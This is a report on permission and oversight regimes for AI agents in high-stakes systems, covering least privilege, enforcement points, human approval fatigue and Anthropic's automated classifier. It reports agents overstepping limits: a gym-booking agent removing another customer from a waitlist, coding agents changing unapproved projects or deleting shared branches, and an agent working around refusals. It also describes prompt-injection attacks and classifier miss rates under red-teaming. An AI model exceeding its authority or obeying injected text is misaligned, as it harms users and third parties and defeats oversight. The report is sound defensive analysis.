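# Permission regimes for AI agents in high-stakes systems: advance approval, expiring permissions and continuous monitoring

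## What a permission regime for AI agents decides

A permission regime for AI agents is the set of rules and technical controls that determine which actions an agent may take, when it may take them, and who can withdraw permission. An AI agent here is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through software tools over many steps. For example, it might read an invoice, look up the supplier and send the payment. Permission matters most in high-stakes systems, such as payment systems, production servers and power grids, where a wrong action can do large or irreversible harm.

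In the simplest regime, a person approves each action just before the agent takes it. This works when the person can review actions about as fast as the agent proposes them. Agents can act much faster than that, so organisations look for ways to make the decision at another time or to have something other than a person make it.

### How an agent acts

A language model by itself only produces text. To turn it into an agent, a developer gives it a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the arguments it takes. The model then writes a structured request, called a tool call, such as "pay invoice 4471, $1,000, to this account". Ordinary software reads the request, runs the matching function and adds the result to the model's input. The model uses that result to choose its next call, and the loop repeats until the task ends.

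*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, treats each individual tool call as the thing that needs permission. This includes calls that only read data, since an agent that looks up a salary can pass the figure on. The review also cites a count of 177,436 agent tools that appeared between November 2024 and February 2026 in public repositories for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. A growing share of those tools take actions rather than only fetch information.

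An AI agent's tool call changes nothing in the outside world until software runs it, so a check between the request and the execution can stop it. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026), which deals with regulated financial systems, contrasts this with older network security, where every consequential request crosses a gateway. A tool call arises in the middle of the model's reasoning, and no check applies to it unless somebody builds one.

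### Credentials and least privilege

A system that receives a request needs a credential, such as a key or token, to show that the sender is allowed to make it. An invoice agent with the company's banking token can do anything the token allows, including things its task doesn't require. This is the reason for the old security principle of least privilege, which is to give an actor only the rights its task requires.

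Credentials often permit more than the decisions behind them. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of the field, describes a user who allows an assistant to send one summary to one recipient, Alice. The system records this decision correctly but then issues a credential that covers sending mail in general. The credential is genuine, so the mail service would also deliver the summary to Bob, even though every component had followed its own rules. A banking token can have the same gap if the finance department meant to allow only payments to registered suppliers for the amounts owed, but the token covers payments of any kind.

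What the task requires also depends on the plan the agent chooses. An agent can write the same report from approved records on the company's own machine, or from a larger dataset that it sends to an outside analysis service. The second plan may need all the permissions it uses, even though the task can be done without that plan. Zhou and Zhang write A(π) for the permissions that a plan π needs and G for those already granted. Among the plans that do the job well enough, the agent should look for one with A(π) ⊆ G before it asks for more permissions. They concede that some plans are hard to compare, because accessing sensitive data internally and disclosing data to an outsider are different risks, and neither is smaller under every policy.

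### Why agents fit neither of the older models

Access control was designed for human employees and fixed programs. An employee gets an account with fairly broad rights, and the employer relies on the employee's judgement, the fear of dismissal, and the limited amount one person can do in an hour. A fixed program gets narrow rights, because an engineer can read the code beforehand and list what it will access. An AI agent has roughly the range of an employee and the speed of a program, but it lacks the safeguards that made it acceptable to give either of them access.

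Nobody can confidently list in advance the permissions an agent will need. In conventional software, the code fixes which function calls which, but Zhou and Zhang note that an agent composes that sequence at run time from its instructions and whatever it has just read. In a draft concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked the public how to establish least privilege for an agent whose required actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed".

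Mobile phone users grant permissions either when they install an app or when the app needs access. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) explain why neither method suits AI agents well. Granting permissions at installation requires knowing the app's needs in advance. Users can instead approve each request as it comes, but this leads to approval fatigue when there are many. Their argument concerns access to personal data, and they accept that consent at installation still suits some tasks, such as connecting an agent to an account. The argument also seems to apply to payments, where the number of requests is an even bigger obstacle.

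Agents can also take orders from strangers through prompt injection, which is text in a web page, file or message that an agent wrongly follows as an instruction. Surapani and colleagues describe an invented case in which a user asks a calendar assistant to summarise the week's meetings, and the body of one invitation contains a request to send salary information to an outside address. Whoever wrote the invitation has no credentials for the salary records or the mailbox, but the agent may have both. If it obeys, the stranger has in effect used the user's authority. On this view, the damage depends more on what the agent is allowed to do at that moment than on how clever the text is. A filter that catches most injected text does not protect well enough against irreversible actions, because the attacker can try again. Surapani and colleagues want a hard limit on the agent's authority as the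 main defence, with filters as a supplement.

Agents can also go wrong without an attacker. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) drew attention to an ABC News report about an assistant that was booking gym classes for its user. The agent made unapproved changes in the booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo this. Acting beyond what the user asked for is overreach. The account is secondhand and the stakes were low, but a check on results alone would have missed the problem because the agent had completed its task.

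A permission regime also has to account for the number of agents, because a company can run many copies of an agent at once, and limits that hold for each copy can fail for the group. Zhou and Zhang describe an agent with permission to buy one item, which passes the job to two purchasing agents, each with an allowance of one. Both stay within their limit, and the company ends up with two items. The remedy is to keep a shared record of the allowance and require each agent to reserve part of it, in one indivisible step, before buying.

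Retries cause a similar excess. The first request times out, the agent sends another, and both go through. Engineers normally guard against this by attaching a fixed identifier to each request, so the service can recognise a repeat. But after a timeout, an agent may reword the request, split it or switch tools, and then the identifier no longer matches.

### Where an enforcement point can sit

An enforcement point is the component that an action must pass through and that can block the action. Its position determines what information it can use to check the action and how easily the action can bypass it.

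The agent's own software is the layer closest to the model. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) presents FORGE, which wraps the function that dispatches an agent's tool calls so that each call goes to a monitor before it runs. FORGE also wraps the functions that send ordinary web requests, because agent code could otherwise reach a service without using the dispatch function.

A proxy, or gateway, sits between the agent and its tools. In *Mandato* (2026), the agent connects to the proxy as though it were the tool server, and the real servers accept connections only from the proxy, so the agent can't bypass it. The component that enforces decisions is small and separate from the one that makes them, and it blocks the call if something fails.

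A proxy has to check the arguments of a call as well as its name. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) gives the example of a routine command that sets how many copies of a service should run. With the argument zero, the command takes the service down, but a list of permitted tool names would let it through. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) also lets the proxy send a lawful but consequential action to a person instead of allowing or refusing it. Proxies tend to lack context. As *Autonomous Action Runtime Management(AARM)* (2026) acknowledges, a gateway has access to the requests and responses, but not to the agent's reasoning or the user's original request unless the agent's software passes them along.

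The target system, such as a bank, database or mail server, comes last. It has final control over the action but can often check little more than whose credential was used. *Bounded Agents* (2026) therefore keeps the target's own authorisation in force and adds a gateway to it.

Surapani and colleagues divide these positions into six finer categories and find the same trade-off throughout. Positions nearer the model offer more context, but those nearer the resource offer more power to refuse. They apply the calendar case to several of the six.

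- At the mail server, the injected message arrives with a valid token and an outside recipient, so the check must either refuse all outside mail or let this message go.
- A wrapper round the mail tool can insist on internal recipients, but it cannot distinguish the injected message from one that the user wanted.
- A guard over the whole workflow, with a record of where each piece of text came from, can refuse for the right reason, and a call that goes round it still escapes.

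They conclude that the checks should be layered. They argue for this without measuring how often each position fails, but it is hard to see how a single position could have both the context and the final control.

### An example: 2,000 invoices a day

Suppose a company lets an agent pay its suppliers. In this invented example, the agent pays 2,000 invoices in an eight-hour day, or one every 14.4 seconds. The invoices average $1,000, so the agent pays out $2 million a day. One payment a day is wrong, and the company loses the full amount, about $1,000 or 0.05% of the money paid.

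A rare fault could also make the agent send ten payments a second, again averaging $1,000. If all of them are wrong and none of the money comes back, the company loses $10,000 a second, and an ordinary day's $2 million is gone in 200 seconds. If the payments stop T seconds after the fault starts, the loss is $10,000 × T. The company loses $100,000 in ten seconds, as much as in a hundred days of ordinary errors, and $3 million in five minutes.

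The two failures need different checks. The daily error resembles the other 1,999 payments in size and pace, so a person or program must examine its content to find it. The fault runs at 144 times the normal rate, so a simple counter can detect and stop it, provided the counter covers all copies of the agent together and can cut off payments within seconds. If the limit is instead one payment a second per copy, ten copies can make ten payments a second without any copy exceeding its limit.

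### The designs, by when the decision falls and who makes it

The designs differ most plainly in timing.

| When the decision falls | Design | What someone decides | For the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before operation | Advance approval | Whether this agent may enter the system, or take a class of actions | Finance tests it on old invoices, then connects it to the bank |
| Before operation | Standing rules and limits | Which kinds of action to allow, refuse or send to a person in all later cases | No payment above $5,000 without a clerk |
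| For a period | Time-limited permission | How long the right lasts unless someone renews it | The banking token lapses when the day's batch ends |
| At each action | Per-request review | Whether this one action may run | A clerk or a second model reads each payment before it leaves |
| During and after | Continuous monitoring | Whether to restrict or stop an agent already at work | A counter suspends payments when the rate jumps |

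Just-in-time access is a strict form of time-limited permission in which the agent gets a privilege only when a task needs it and loses it afterwards. In this report, monitoring includes the power to act on the findings. In a July notice, ASD (2026) lists live monitoring, alerts and logs together with mechanisms to interrupt or halt the agent.

Later decisions generally rest on better information. A tester sees only how the agent behaves in trials, a reviewer sees the actual payment, and a monitor also sees the consequences, some of which may by then be permanent. How long a decision can safely wait therefore depends on whether anyone can undo the action. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, makes reversibility one of the properties that should govern how much freedom an agent gets, and classes financial trades, database deletions and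 outgoing emails as irreversible.

Who decides is a separate question from when. The decision may be made by a person, a second AI model, or fixed code that applies a rule somebody wrote earlier. Michael and Roesner (2026) found all three among the 21 proposed systems they surveyed in *How Agents Ask for Permission*. The person may be the user, someone at the organisation that runs the agent, or someone at an outside authority, and this choice affects who is liable.

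Zhou and Zhang also distinguish between informing a decision and having the right to make it, a distinction that is easy to overlook in practice. An agent may look up a supplier's account in the company's register, but an invoice that asks for payment to a new account is only evidence that somebody wants the money sent there. Restricting the form of an answer does not solve this problem. Even if a source can answer only "yes" or "no" when asked whether a draft is approved for release, a "yes" can still result in confidential text leaving the company, so someone must first establish that the source has the right to approve the release.

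Working systems combine the designs, probably because no single one is enough. In the invoice agent example, neither a $5,000 limit nor a rate counter would stop a wrong payment of $900. A clerk might catch it, but could not keep up with ten payments a second. Surapani and colleagues propose sorting actions by risk: routine reads proceed under a narrow token and are logged, medium-risk operations must pass a check at the server, and payments, deletions and deployments need their owner's approval.

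Official advice also favours combining controls. In May, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) and five partner agencies issued guidance recommending restricted access, layered defences and continuous monitoring together. ASD (2026) goes further in its summary of that guidance, telling organisations to limit agents to low-risk tasks. Taken literally, this would keep agents out of high-stakes systems for now.

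People usually look to aviation, finance and cyber-security for experience with combining advance approval, expiring permissions and continuous monitoring. Each of these fields had to allow fast or dangerous systems to operate, such as aircraft, trading programs and software with access to a whole network, even though nobody could approve each action they took.

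## A person reviews every request

In per-request review, the agent's software holds each tool call and displays an approval prompt, which briefly describes the action and has buttons to allow or refuse it. The agent waits until the reviewer answers. If the reviewer allows the call, it runs. If the reviewer refuses, the model receives the refusal as input for planning its next step.

### What the prompt shows and what approval releases

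A clerk reviewing the invoice agent's requests might see "pay invoice 4471, $1,000, to this account". The clerk can compare the amount with the invoice, but can't tell from the prompt whether the agent took the account number from the supplier register or copied it from a fraudulent email. The prompt also wouldn't show that an earlier request for the same invoice had timed out but still gone through.

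Coding agents leave similar gaps. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports on interviews with 18 software practitioners who use these agents and a later survey of 115. Participants cared about what could go wrong and whether they could undo it. A permanent change to system settings is more serious than deleting a file that has a backup. The researchers want vendors to state in the approval prompt whether a rollback exists and how it would work.

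Approval can also allow more than the reviewer intended. One interviewee approved an action, and the agent did something they hadn't expected. Another gave an agent access to a whole workspace so that it could change one project, and it changed other projects too. That agent stayed within its permissions, so a check on permissions alone would have missed the problem. Approving a script by name carries the same risk, because the approval covers whatever the script contains. Clicking "don't ask again" applies one approval to future requests as well.

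A refusal can leave unclear how much the user meant to rule out. One interviewee refused several requests while debugging with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The agent eventually stopped asking and took another approach, and the interviewee could not tell whether that approach respected the limits the refusals were meant to set. Such workarounds are often welcome, for example when the agent finds a way to finish the job without sensitive data. But a "no" to opening a password file might mean "leave this file alone" or "do nothing that needs my password". Salerno and colleagues want prompts to let users say which they mean.

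### How people answer

Of the 107 survey participants who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. Most said they check more closely when a request would let the agent write, delete or gain extra privileges (76.6%) or when the request is unexpected (63.6%). A third said they had become less careful over time.

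In the interviews, the main reasons for approving requests with little scrutiny were volume, familiarity and deadlines. One practitioner objected that having to click something every ten seconds defeats the point of being faster. Another worried about permissions at first but stopped caring after seeing that the requests were much alike. This approval fatigue complicates any system that learns from a user's past answers. A long run of approvals may reflect tiredness or a deadline, so Salerno and colleagues advise against treating it as a preference. Their figures come from volunteers describing their own habits, and people probably overstate how careful they are.

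Usage records give a less favorable picture of human review. In August, Anthropic reported in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of permission prompts. Salerno and colleagues cite an earlier figure of 93% for the same product.

A 97% approval rate is consistent with careful review, because a perfectly attentive reviewer would approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. Anthropic accepts that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. When Claude Code presents a plan for approval before starting work, users reject it 39% of the time, about thirteen times as often as they reject a single command. Part of that gap must arise because people also reject a plan when they would merely prefer a different one. Still, the rejections show that users of coding agents do not approve everything that appears on the screen.

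Many users also avoid the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Often the rule covers every program in a language such as Python, which in practice allows almost anything. Anthropic also found that 62% of users had at some point switched prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed. An organisation that believes a person reviews every request may therefore be wrong about many of its sessions.

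### A dangerous command in front of 1,053 testers

To test whether reviewers notice dangerous requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what the testers understood to be a coding study. They worked in an environment set up for the test and knew that someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour was being measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it never ran anything harmful.

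The testers stopped the command in 143 of 1,053 cases, or 13.6%. Anthropic then put the same commands to its automated reviewer, a second model that checks each tool call, which blocked 937, or 89%. The automated reviewer blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved, and the testers stopped six that the reviewer allowed. By subtraction, both stopped 137 and neither stopped 110.

People also did worse as sessions went on. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. The automated reviewer's blocking rate did not change with the length of the session.

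With a sample this size, chance could move the 13.6% by only about two percentage points either way. Other doubts matter more:

- Anthropic paid for the study and published it in the announcement that made automated review the default in its own product. A vendor collected the data, which helps a little, but no independent group has repeated the work.
- The testers were not working on their own code. A developer who might lose a real project has more reason to read, and a better idea of what a normal command looks like there. On the other hand, people who know that they are under evaluation may take more care than usual, so the direction of the error isn't obvious.
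- Each tester met a single planted command. The fall from 17% to 5% therefore compares different people at different points, and does not follow anyone as they tire. Testers who got through 50 prompts may have been faster clickers from the start.
- Anthropic reports no false-alarm rate for the study. A reviewer who refuses everything catches every dangerous command, so a catch rate alone cannot rank two reviewers.

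None of this seems likely to make 13.6% reassuring. The commands were designed to be clearly dangerous, and a harmful payment or configuration change usually looks more ordinary. The finding also matches what practitioners say about themselves and the results of a 113-person comparison of permission designs, in which people had explicitly approved most of the overreach that occurred.

### 711 warnings at Citigroup

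Finance has a well-documented case of a person clicking through warnings. On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London broker-dealer meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million. Two British regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), later fined the firm a total of about £61.6 million and described the morning almost minute by minute in their notices.

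According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the field for their value. That created a basket of 349 stocks worth $444 billion. The trader checked the size in a field that depended on an outside price feed, which was down. The software substituted a price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected to see. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct total.

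At 08:56 a pop-up listed 711 warnings. Only the first 18 lines were visible without scrolling, and the software did not require anyone to scroll. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) counts 65 of the warnings as hard blocks, which a trader could not override. The rest were soft blocks that a trader could override. One soft block concerned the total value of the basket, which was wrong, but because of the missing feed it read "Due to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found". The trader had two buttons, "Override soft warnings" and "Cancel all", and chose the first.

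The hard blocks removed $248 billion of orders. A second pop-up, for final confirmation, showed the value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK". Further automatic controls stopped most of these orders, but $1.4 billion of shares had been traded by the time the trader noticed a strange risk figure and cancelled, some 14 minutes after placing the order. A broad index of European shares fell by just over 4% at one point, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

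Bad design explains the first click fairly well but not the second, because the second pop-up did show the total, which was more than 3,000 times what the trader intended. Someone who has just dismissed 711 warnings to get on with a trade may be in no state to read another. The PRA concluded that the pop-ups were a weak control because traders could easily click through them. Both regulators put more weight on the lack of a hard limit on the value of a whole basket. Citigroup's New York desk had such a limit, set at $4 billion at the time of the incident, and the FCA found that the same control in London would have cancelled everything.

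The case differs from agent review because the trader was checking their own order and had reason to believe in it. A clerk who reviews an agent's request has no such attachment but knows less about how the request came about.

### Login prompts at Uber, and number matching

In September 2022, an attacker exploited approval fatigue at Uber. According to Uber's *Security update* (2022), the attacker had probably bought a contractor's password on the dark web after malware infected the contractor's own device. Uber also required the contractor to approve each login, so the attacker kept trying to log in. Each attempt sent the contractor another request, and the contractor eventually accepted one.

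From there the attacker got into several other employees' accounts and gained elevated permissions in tools such as Slack, the company's messaging system. The attacker downloaded internal messages and took information from a tool the finance team used for invoices. When Uber wrote the update a few days later, it had seen no sign that the attacker had reached the systems behind its apps or the databases with customers' payment details. The contractor had refused or ignored all the requests but one, and approving that one let the attacker in.

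The following month, CISA's *Implementing Number Matching in MFA Applications* (2022) described the technique, which it calls MFA (multifactor authentication) fatigue or push bombing. Someone with a stolen password triggers up to hundreds of prompts in a short time, until the user approves one by accident, out of annoyance, or in the belief that it is genuine. CISA recommends number matching for firms that cannot yet adopt something stronger.

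1. Someone enters the username and password on the login screen.
2. The login screen displays a number, new for each attempt.
3. The user's phone displays a prompt that asks for that number.
4. The login succeeds only if the user types the number into the phone.

When the attacker starts the login, the number appears on the attacker's screen, so the user has no number to copy and can't approve the login with an irritated tap. Sending more prompts gains the attacker nothing. Number matching is still a stopgap, because it doesn't stop phishing, in which the attacker tricks the user into taking part in the login. A separate CISA fact sheet, *Implementing Phishing-Resistant MFA*, rates it as resistant to push bombing but vulnerable to phishing. The extra step is also less convenient. Microsoft has dropped the number for people who sign in on the same device that receives the prompt, but has kept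 it for sign-ins from another device, according to a change log for its sign-in service, *Microsoft Entra ID*.

Number matching works because it requires information that only the rightful user can see. It does not make anyone think harder, and copying it directly to agents would achieve little, because a clerk who typed a code printed in the payment prompt would show only that they had looked at the prompt. A closer equivalent would leave the account number out of the prompt and make the clerk enter its last four digits from the supplier register. If the agent had taken the account number from a fraudulent invoice, the digits would not match. Nobody appears to have tested this for agents, and it would lengthen every review.

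### What review costs for 2,000 invoices

If a clerk spends 30 seconds on each of the invoice agent's 2,000 daily payments, reviewing them all takes 16.7 hours, which is more than two clerks can do in an eight-hour day. At a catch rate of 13.6%, review saves an average of $136 of the $1,000 lost each day to the one wrong payment, or about $8 per hour of clerk time. The testers' catch rate after 50 prompts, a number the clerk would reach in 25 minutes, was 5%. At that rate, review would save about $3 per hour.

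The catch rate here comes from coding, and no one has shown that it applies to invoices. A clerk comparing an invoice with the supplier register has a narrower task than a tester judging an unfamiliar shell command, and could well do better. But even a clerk who never missed anything would save only $1,000 a day, or $60 an hour, before counting delays to good payments.

More generally, reviewing a request is worth the money when

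p × c × L > w × t

where p is the chance that the request is wrong, c the chance that the reviewer catches it, L the loss if nobody does, w the reviewer's cost per hour and t the time the review takes. Suppose a clerk costs $30 an hour. Thirty seconds then cost 25 cents, and the average invoice returns 0.0005 × 0.136 × $1,000, or about 7 cents. Now take a payment of $10,000 to a bank account that the company has never used before, and suppose that one such payment in a hundred is wrong. Ten minutes of a clerk's time cost $5 and return 0.01 × 0.136 × $10,000, or $13.60. Here review pays even at the testers' poor catch rate, and a clerk with ten minutes to spend would presumably catch more than that.

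The prompt also slows the agent down, an advantage this calculation leaves out. In the runaway fault, the agent tries to send ten payments of $1,000 every second, or $36 million an hour. When a clerk has to approve each payment, no more than 120 can leave in an hour. If the clerk noticed nothing unusual and stopped only 13.6% of them, the company would lose about $104,000 in an hour. That is less than 0.3% of the unreviewed loss, and almost all of the reduction comes from the delay. A button that approves the whole queue at once would remove this protection, much as the override button did at Citigroup. A rate limit would provide the same protection without a clerk.

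### The case for keeping people in the loop

The testers faced a long run of near-identical questions with one dangerous item among them, which is about the worst format for human judgement, so their result is not enough to conclude that people are bad at reviewing requests. A defender of human review can accept the whole result and still argue that people should get few decisions, and that each should matter and come with enough explanation to judge it.

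The plan-rejection rate is the best evidence for this view, although it measures how often people object, not how often they are right to. A plan shows the reviewer the purpose of the work and gives them a chance to redirect it before the agent acts. People also know things that no system has recorded, such as that a supplier is in dispute with the company or that the user meant last year's report. Even after publishing the figures against manual approval, Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

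Better approval prompts would help. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, a research agenda by authors at RAND, the security firm Irregular and other organisations, treat the reviewer's attention as the scarcest resource in any approval system. They suggest giving the reviewer a short summary with the details one click away, providing a way to check the summary against the raw data, and showing the riskiest part of the action first. They also propose letting agents continue provisionally while a request waits, provided the system can reverse the work if the reviewer refuses. The invoice agent, for example, could prepare the day's payments and have the bank hold them until a clerk had looked at the doubtful ones.

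In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 98.1% of practitioners said they were more willing to grant read-only access than other permissions, and 56.1% said they would never give an agent full administrator rights. A regime that allowed reads without review and required approval only for deletions and privileged commands would match these stated preferences. It would also resemble the sorting by risk that Surapani and colleagues propose.

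This defence has two problems. First, something has to select the few requests that a person will review, and the person never sees the ones it passes over, such as the wrong $900 payment under a $5,000 limit. Second, people don't always pay close attention to a request just because it is important. The Citigroup trader's order for $196 billion was displayed on the screen, but the trader had no reason to stop and compare it with the $58 million they had in mind. A prompt showing both numbers together could have given them one.

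### Two-person approval

For the most serious actions, organisations often require one person to prepare or request the action and another to approve it. The system acts only when it has both the request and the approval. Each person uses their own credential, so a thief or a dishonest employee must persuade or deceive a second person. Two-person approval also catches honest mistakes, provided that the second person actually checks the request. Citigroup's two pop-ups didn't provide this protection, because the same trader answered both.

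Suppose two clerks check every invoice and each misses a wrong payment with probability m. If their mistakes are independent, both miss it with probability m². At the testers' rate, m is 0.864 and m² is about 0.75, so together the clerks catch about 25% of the wrong payments, for a combined 33 hours of work a day. Two independent reviewers who each catch 89% would together miss only 1.2%.

Independence does most of the work in that last figure, and it is a strong assumption. If the mistakes have a correlation of ρ, the chance that both reviewers miss is

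m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

If each reviewer misses 11% of bad requests (m = 0.11) and the correlation between their misses is 0.5 (ρ = 0.5, a value chosen only for illustration), both reviewers miss 6.1% of bad requests, about five times as many as if their misses were independent. At ρ = 1, the second reviewer catches none of the bad requests that the first misses.

Gekker and colleagues argue that two-person approval is effective because the reviewers bring different context and make fairly uncorrelated errors. Two AI agents are likely to share blind spots if their models were trained on similar data. They may also be vulnerable to the same adversarial input, so an injected instruction that causes the first agent to request a payment could cause the second to approve it. Giving the second model a different name or stricter instructions does not change its training. Gekker and colleagues therefore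 advise against relying on agents to review agents as a main safeguard, and prefer human review, limits built into hardware, or mathematical proof that a system cannot do certain things. Their case rests on reasoning, and they do not measure how correlated the agents' errors are. The paper discloses that some of them work for companies that sell security testing or tools for overseeing agents.

A model followed by a person should be a more independent pair of reviewers, but the tester study gives some reason for caution there too. The automated reviewer missed 116 of the dangerous commands. The testers would have stopped about 16 of those if their catches had been independent of the model's, but they stopped only six. Adding the person raised the share of dangerous commands caught by at least one of the two from 89.0% to 89.6%. Some commands may look innocent to people and models alike, and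 a second reviewer who sees only the same line of text has little chance of spotting them. The second reviewer would probably be more useful with different information, such as the supplier register or a phone call to the supplier.

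## A model reviews every request

A second AI model can review the agent's requests instead of a human. It doesn't tire, and the agent waits only as long as the model takes to answer. The best-documented example is the reviewer in Claude Code's auto mode, which Anthropic introduced in March 2026. Anthropic calls this reviewer the classifier.

### One command through auto mode

Anthropic's March engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* includes a case adapted from the company's log of internal incidents. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work in a code repository). The agent listed the branches on the shared server, selected those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

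1. The list of branches arrives from the server as a tool result. A probe scans it for text that looks like a prompt injection. If it finds any, it attaches a warning before the agent receives the list.
2. The agent issues the delete command, and Claude Code compares it with the user's allow, ask and deny rules. Reading files and editing them inside the project need no further review. Auto mode ignores allow rules broad enough to permit almost any code, such as one covering every Python command. No rule settles this command, so it goes to the classifier.
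3. The classifier gives a quick yes or no, under instructions to lean towards blocking. Most commands pass here and run.
4. If the first answer is to block, the same model reads the same material again and reasons before it answers. It checks the block rules, then the exceptions, then what the user asked for. Here the request was vague and the deletion irreversible, so it blocks the command.
5. The agent receives the reason for the block and an instruction to find a safer approach without trying to get around it.
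6. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and the user approves actions by hand.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Claude Code removes the agent's explanations, which might lead the classifier to accept a bad action, and the tool results, which might contain injected text. But without them, if the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier can't determine whether the agent got the job number from a real query or made it up. A payment reviewer built this way would have no more information than the clerk about where an account number came from. When Anthropic included the explanations and results, the classifier did worse on its test of overreach. When it received only tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly requested.

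According to Anthropic's current documentation, *Permission modes*, the classifier now also reads the project's file of standing instructions. If a command could discard unsaved work, the classifier's input also shows whether there is any. If the classifier gives no usable answer, Claude Code blocks the action.

The user's messages can change the model's decision. If the user says "don't push", the model blocks later pushes until the user withdraws the instruction, although the instruction can be lost when the software shortens a long conversation. Anthropic also distinguishes soft blocks, which a user can lift by asking for the exact action, from hard blocks, which no request can lift. For example, "force-push this branch" lifts the soft block on overwriting the branch's history on the server, but "clean up the repo" does not. The block on sending sensitive data outside is a hard block.

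### Misses and false blocks

A reviewer can let a harmful action through or block a harmless one. In March, Anthropic measured both errors for the quick answer alone and for the whole process.

| Test set | Error measured | Quick answer only | Whole process |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real cases of overreach | Harmful actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
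| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Harmful actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second reading removes nearly all the false blocks but also allows some actions that the first had rightly stopped. The test included only 52 cases of overreach, so sampling error alone means the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly classified the action as dangerous but wrongly judged that the user had consented to it. In one case, a user had said "clean up the PR" (a PR is a set of proposed changes), and the classifier treated this as permission to force-push. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions, but every version it tried made the results worse overall.

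At the 89% catch rate from the tester study, the invoice agent's one wrong payment a day would cost the company an average of $110, down from $1,000. At a false-block rate of 0.4%, the reviewer would also stop about eight good payments a day. If a clerk spent ten minutes on each blocked payment, the work would take about an hour and a half a day and cost $45 at $30 an hour. If the reviewer used only the quick answer, it would stop about 170 good payments a day, which would take the clerk 28 hours to check. These rates come from different sets of coding actions, so they can only illustrate what might happen with invoices.

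The loss from the runaway fault, which makes ten wrong payments a second, depends more on the pause than on the reviewer's catch rate. If the reviewer has an independent 89% chance of blocking each payment, the three blocks in a row that trigger the pause come after about four attempts on average, and the company loses about $420. But when an agent runs unattended, nobody is there to take over. In March, Claude Code ended an unattended run after repeated blocks. The current version refuses the blocked action and lets the agent carry on. An invoice agent built that way would lose 11% of $10,000 a second, or almost $4 million an hour, compared with about $104,000 with the slow clerk. And if the faulty payments all look alike, the reviewer may pass every one.

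### The precedent of card-fraud scoring

Banks have used automated review on card payments for decades. When a customer pays, a statistical model scores the payment for fraud risk in a few milliseconds, using details such as the amount, the merchant, the location and the card's recent history. The bank typically accepts payments with low scores and refuses those with high ones. If the score falls in between, the bank may ask the customer to confirm the payment.

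The threshold depends on what each error costs. Let p be the probability of fraud, L the loss if the bank accepts a fraudulent payment, and C the cost of refusing an honest customer. Refusal is the cheaper choice when

p × L > (1 − p) × C, or p > C / (C + L)

If L is $500 and C is $20, the bank should refuse any payment with a fraud risk above about 3.8%. Among customers refused right at that threshold, 25 of every 26 are honest. A lower threshold stops more fraud but also turns away more honest customers.

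For a coding agent, C is often small because a false block usually leads to one retry. L can be very large if the action would destroy a production database. Under the formula, the reviewer should therefore block such actions on slight suspicion and be more lenient with actions the user can undo.

Banks have some advantages, though. Cardholders complain about charges they don't recognise, which gives the bank a large, steady supply of confirmed misses to learn from. Anthropic had 52 real cases of overreach. The payment amount limits the loss, and the bank can often recover the money. A fraud model also works from numbers and categories, so a thief can't use written arguments to sway its decision.

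### Later tests of auto mode

When Anthropic made auto mode the default in August, it published three further comparisons. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It gave Anthropic attacks that had succeeded, which Anthropic used to strengthen the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings. Apollo then tested the classifier on attacks Anthropic had never seen. It caught about half of those it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across the shared and withheld attacks together, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The withheld set is the better evidence, since Anthropic could not tune the classifier to it. The tests used deliberate attacks, so 7% isn't an estimate of the miss rate in ordinary use.

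Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test 72 prompt-injection scenarios, each ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models running in auto mode. But even with all permission checks off, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded an average of 0.09% of the time, so auto mode had few left to stop. The effect of review was clearer with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Attacks on it succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with OpenAI's automated reviewer, a reduction of about two thirds. OpenAI has since updated that reviewer.

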